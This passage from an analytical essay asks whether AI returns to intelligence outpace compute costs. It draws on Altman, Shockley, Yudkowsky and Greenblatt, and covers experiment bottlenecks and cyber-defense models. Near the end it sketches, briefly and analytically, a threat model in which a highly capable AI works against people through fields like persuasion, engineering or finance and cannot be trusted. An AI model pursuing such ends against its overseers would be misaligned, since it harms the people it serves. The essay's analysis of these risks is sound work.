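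Each row averages several challenges, and an average can rise gradually even if each challenge has its own sharp threshold. The difficulty labels are also imperfect, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Still, a forecaster who had seen only Zero Energy would have expected far too much from GPT-6 Astra on the other tasks.

### Does value rise faster than ability?

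The third of Altman's *Three Observations* is that the value of intelligence is "super-exponential". If this is right, value could grow faster than compute even though ability grows only with the logarithm of compute.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability and costs ten times as much. The table compares three ways that value could grow:

| Compute | Ability | Each unit triples value | Each unit multiplies value by 10 | Units multiply value by 3, then 6, then 12 |
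|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 100 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 27 | 1,000 | 216 |

If each unit of ability triples value, value grows exponentially but falls further behind cost. If each unit multiplies value by ten, value keeps up with cost. In the last column, value grows super-exponentially because the multiplier also grows. The third tenfold increase in cost multiplies value by 12, so spending becomes more worthwhile as it rises.

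Altman gives no data to show which column is right, and his company needs investors who believe in something like the last one. There are some reasons to expect value to rise quickly, at least at first. The first minds able to solve a new class of problems would find many valuable ones unsolved. Solving one problem also often makes others solvable, because inventions build on earlier ones.

But the value of an ability may fall once it becomes common. The defender expects customers to send each task to the cheapest model that can do it reliably, which would keep prices close to the cost of running the models. On the defender's figures, that cost rises only about tenfold for every 100 IQ points. Altman's second observation, that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, also suggests that high prices wouldn't last. Something with a low price can still benefit society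 greatly, as clean water does.

### How much more the best researchers produce

In many ordinary jobs, the top 10 percent of workers produce about a quarter of the output, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021). For scientific citations, startup profits and media sales, the top 10 percent account for between a third and almost all of the total.

Small advantages can produce large differences in results when they multiply together. Shockley (1957) found in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* that some researchers published at least 50 times as fast as others. He proposed that publishing a paper means clearing about eight hurdles, such as choosing a good problem and writing up the result, and that a researcher's output depends on the product of the chances of clearing each one. The blog post *William Shockley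 on what makes a person who publishes* calculates that someone 50 percent better than average at all eight would produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times as many papers. Someone 63 percent better at each would produce about 50 times as many.

By the same arithmetic, one weakness could hold AI back. If an AI system were 50 percent better than people at seven of the steps but only a tenth as good at choosing problems, it would produce just 1.7 times as much as they do.

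The number of papers a scientist publishes is a poor measure of the value of their work. *The Science of Career* notes that Einstein published 248 papers, while Peter Higgs, who predicted the Higgs boson, had published only 25 by the age of 84, and Gregor Mendel published seven. Differences in output also have causes other than ability. Kwiek and Szymula (2024) describe a study of 1,040 scientists at a Belgian university, which found that high early output led to more output later. A slight early lead can help a researcher attract money and collaborators, which can make the lead much larger.

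So a fiftyfold difference in the number of papers doesn't mean that a small increase in intelligence makes someone 50 times as useful. Comparing researchers with the same resources would give better evidence. Greenblatt's impression in the Redwood Research post is that the best research scientist at an AI company is much better than the median one at turning compute for experiments into progress, but he doesn't measure the difference.

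### Better minds or more minds?

Yudkowsky thinks that using computing power to add more minds helps least, using it to make minds larger or faster helps more, and using it to improve their design helps most. This ranking is informal, but he has several reasons for it.

No number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual work. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Groups also lose effort in communication. If someone split a computer into ten parts that could exchange only a little information, the parts could never do better than the original and would often do worse.

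Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov played against the world over the internet in 1999. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The world team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the voters had 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov.

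The game is weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than Kasparov, and a majority vote is a poor way to combine their ideas.

**Many less capable minds can match a better one on some tasks.** If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Making many attempts works well when success is easy to recognize, as in finding a password or a proof that a computer can check.

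The slope determines whether money is better spent on extra attempts or on a better model. A model trained with ten times the compute costs about 3.2 times as much to run, so the older model can make 3.2 attempts for the price of one by the newer model. On a very hard task, this makes the older model about 3.2 times as likely to succeed as it would be with one attempt. At Greenblatt's 18 IQ points per order of magnitude, the newer model's odds on one attempt are 4.9 times the older model's, so the newer model is only slightly better for the money. At the defender's 50 points, its odds are 81 times the older model's, which is far more than the extra attempts provide.

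In practice, extra attempts often help less than this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. They also help little when nobody can tell which answer is right, as with many decisions about strategy. An AI developer can also run many copies of a more capable model. In Greenblatt's projection, the systems that far surpass the best people also run as 20 million fast copies.

### Waiting for experiments

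Better thinking doesn't build telescopes or make cells grow faster. Yudkowsky accepts that some fields are limited more by a lack of instruments than by a lack of thought. He writes that if all astronomers could think twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time.

Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with half a month of thinking and half a month of experiments. Thinking 200 times faster cuts the total from ten months to about five, and even faster thinking would save little more. But if better judgment also let the researchers choose more informative experiments and finish in two rounds, the project would take about one month. So a shortage of experiments limits the value of fast thinking more than the value of good thinking.

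Yudkowsky also argues that because most laboratories close at night, they seem to be limited more by researchers' time than by equipment. This is reasonable for laboratories with cheap equipment, but it assumes research is done at human speed. If thinking became much faster, experiments would quickly become the bottleneck. Investors would then have a strong reason to pay for better instruments and robots, although these take time to build.

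His own example of a way around the problem hasn't worked so far. In 2013 he suggested that if someone could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, machines built from individual molecules would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the structure of single proteins in 2020, and no such technology has followed. AlphaFold also learned from structures that scientists had spent decades determining in laboratories. This shows that removing one intellectual obstacle may leave many practical ones, though it doesn't show what a superintelligence could do with the same data.

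### Do returns flatten just above the human level?

Some tasks leave almost no room above human performance. Even a far more intelligent player can't beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that more important fields also have sharply diminishing returns a little beyond the human range, even if there is no sign of this within that range. Being 6 SDs better than the best person in such a field might not help much.

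He suggests comparing good and excellent people in a field. Where the best do far better than the merely good, as he believes they do in AI research, returns probably don't flatten immediately. 80,000 Hours found that output often becomes even more unequal within groups of high performers, which supports his argument, with the same caveat about luck and accumulated advantages.

Yudkowsky's argument that bottlenecks are unlikely to lie just above the human level concerns how hard it is to increase ability, but returns to ability could flatten even if increasing it stayed easy. He considers this possibility separately, in a scenario where people can already understand nearly everything useful that physics allows. Every future technology people can imagine seems to be one they could understand, which favors the scenario. He doesn't find this convincing, and people would struggle to imagine a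 technology they couldn't understand. Even if the scenario is right, a technology people could understand might take them a century to invent, so a mind that found it in a year would have a large advantage.

Greenblatt adds that AI systems usually have several ways to reach a goal. If returns flatten in one field, such as persuasion, a system might still succeed through engineering or finance. AI's advantage would stay small only if returns flattened in most of the fields that matter.

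### People with AI tools

People could use tools to compete with advanced AI. If those tools were nearly as good as the best AI system, the relevant gap would be between that system and the tools, which could be much smaller than the gap between the system and an unaided person.

Developers already give some defenders less restricted models. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber for people who protect computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 1.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking ability "High", one level below the "Critical" rating it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra.

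A short lag usually makes little difference. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and each order of magnitude adds 18 IQ points, a tool four months behind the best model is 6 points behind, and the best model's odds of success are only 1.7 times as good. But a lag that short can still be decisive on particular tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released about four months later, always succeeded.

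Defenders have some advantages that the test left out. They know their own network, can fix flaws before an attack, and can watch for intruders. According to Thesis9, OpenAI also offers approved security workers a less restricted version of GPT-6.2, which could remove the lag when the attacker is a person using a public model.

It would help much less if the most capable AI system were working against people. They couldn't trust that system's advice, so they would have to depend on a weaker system, and they would still need time to understand the weaker system's advice and act on it.
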